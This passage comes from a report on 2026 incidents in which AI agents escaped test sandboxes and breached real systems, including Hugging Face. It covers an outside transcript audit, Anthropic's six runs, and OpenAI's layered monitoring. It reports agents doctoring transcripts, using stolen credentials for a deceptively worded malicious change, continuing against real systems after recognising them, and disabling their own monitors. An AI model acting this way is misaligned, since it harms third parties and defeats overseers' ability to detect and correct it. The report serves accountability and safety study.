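| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
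| Found neither | 1 |

(Their more detailed breakdown totals 101, so one message may appear twice.) Some of the six came from periods that a restart had erased from the transcript, or from after the transcript ended.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that they have transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts include only a little over 90% of the activity itself. The 90% figure fits the sample, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. The sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%", because finding 99 agents out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%.

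The test can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because that agent would be missing from both records. Some agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package server. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had regained administrator access to the server and could have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues consider deletion unlikely but can't rule it out. Agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so even a raw record needs checking against an independent source.

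The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to be close together, so the typical error for other actions is probably larger.

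### Three concerns about the AI readers

The researchers warn, first, that they may not have caught all of the AI readers' errors. They did catch several:

- An agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A classifier dated one event to before the message board existed, which the researchers now think is wrong.
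- An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that didn't hold up.

The second concern is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, which it described in harmless-sounding terms. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

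Finally, the AI readers might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, so the researchers were relying on a participant to describe the attack. They didn't notice any lies, but aren't confident they would have. A different company's model could check a random sample of the same transcripts, although OpenAI might not want to share them.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they also say an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help in the time they had, and the estimate of 65 working years supports that.

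### What the outsiders weren't allowed to examine

METR and Redwood took no payment apart from the model use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version had over 100. They say the report mentions every important omission they know of. They also admit that some of their decisions took into account the worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

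The scope restricted the researchers more. It covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned changes. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on July 6. As a result, they could check what the agents did in the attack, but not why people at OpenAI failed to act on the earlier signals. To learn why, outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account, in which the company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

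The outsiders had no direct access to OpenAI's systems either, and had to ask for each set of data. Their report improved a lot because they kept asking. On August 3 they proposed a fuller set of transcripts, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set about two weeks later, after the tracing test had shown how much was missing.

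### How Anthropic found six runs among 141,006

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 23 staff began looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off, and stopped all cyber evaluations. By July 24, they had identified six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

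The immediate cause of Anthropic's incidents was different from that of OpenAI's. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, four runs reached the same organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued. In another case, software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

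The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for up to three months, but no live alarm detected the runs. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time, checking internet access more carefully before the tests, and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly might have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner.

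Someone reading runs at random would have had to read about 39% of the 141,006 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six. An alarm for any internet traffic from a sealed test machine would have been much simpler. The UK's AI Security Institute discovered its own case through a network alert.

Both companies had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason not to block an agent's actions during a test, but not a reason to stop watching them. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

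### What the two companies changed

Anthropic said in July that it would extend continuous monitoring of its test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could run the relevant models. This would give METR broader access than it had at OpenAI, where it couldn't query the main model. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also strengthened its security, reorganised, and temporarily halted AI training, though the summary doesn't specify which training.

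In August, OpenAI announced that it was extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to cover training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Responders to an urgent alarm are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That expectation could have made a difference on June 27, when the run continued even though responders knew the activity was genuine.

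In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the new monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, sets out four layers of monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains them as follows:

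1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code to check what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

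The fourth layer provides the independent source that a transcript needs. OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes missed ten similar cases, there would be a 40% chance that this sample included at least one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent writes a handoff summary.

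OpenAI has since kept expanding the system. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that was announced on November 9. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18 the monitoring covered all internal uses in which models have tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), dated December 3, lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways the company measures whether its models behave as intended, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

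OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The "first escape" here was probably a later step than the agents' first internet access, because OpenAI's August report lists successful internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data.

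Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. The replay also used an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Agents may also interfere with the monitors. OpenAI reported two cases in October in which agents weakened its monitoring during routine coding work, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Outside testing is probably a better guide to such problems. Analysts from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.
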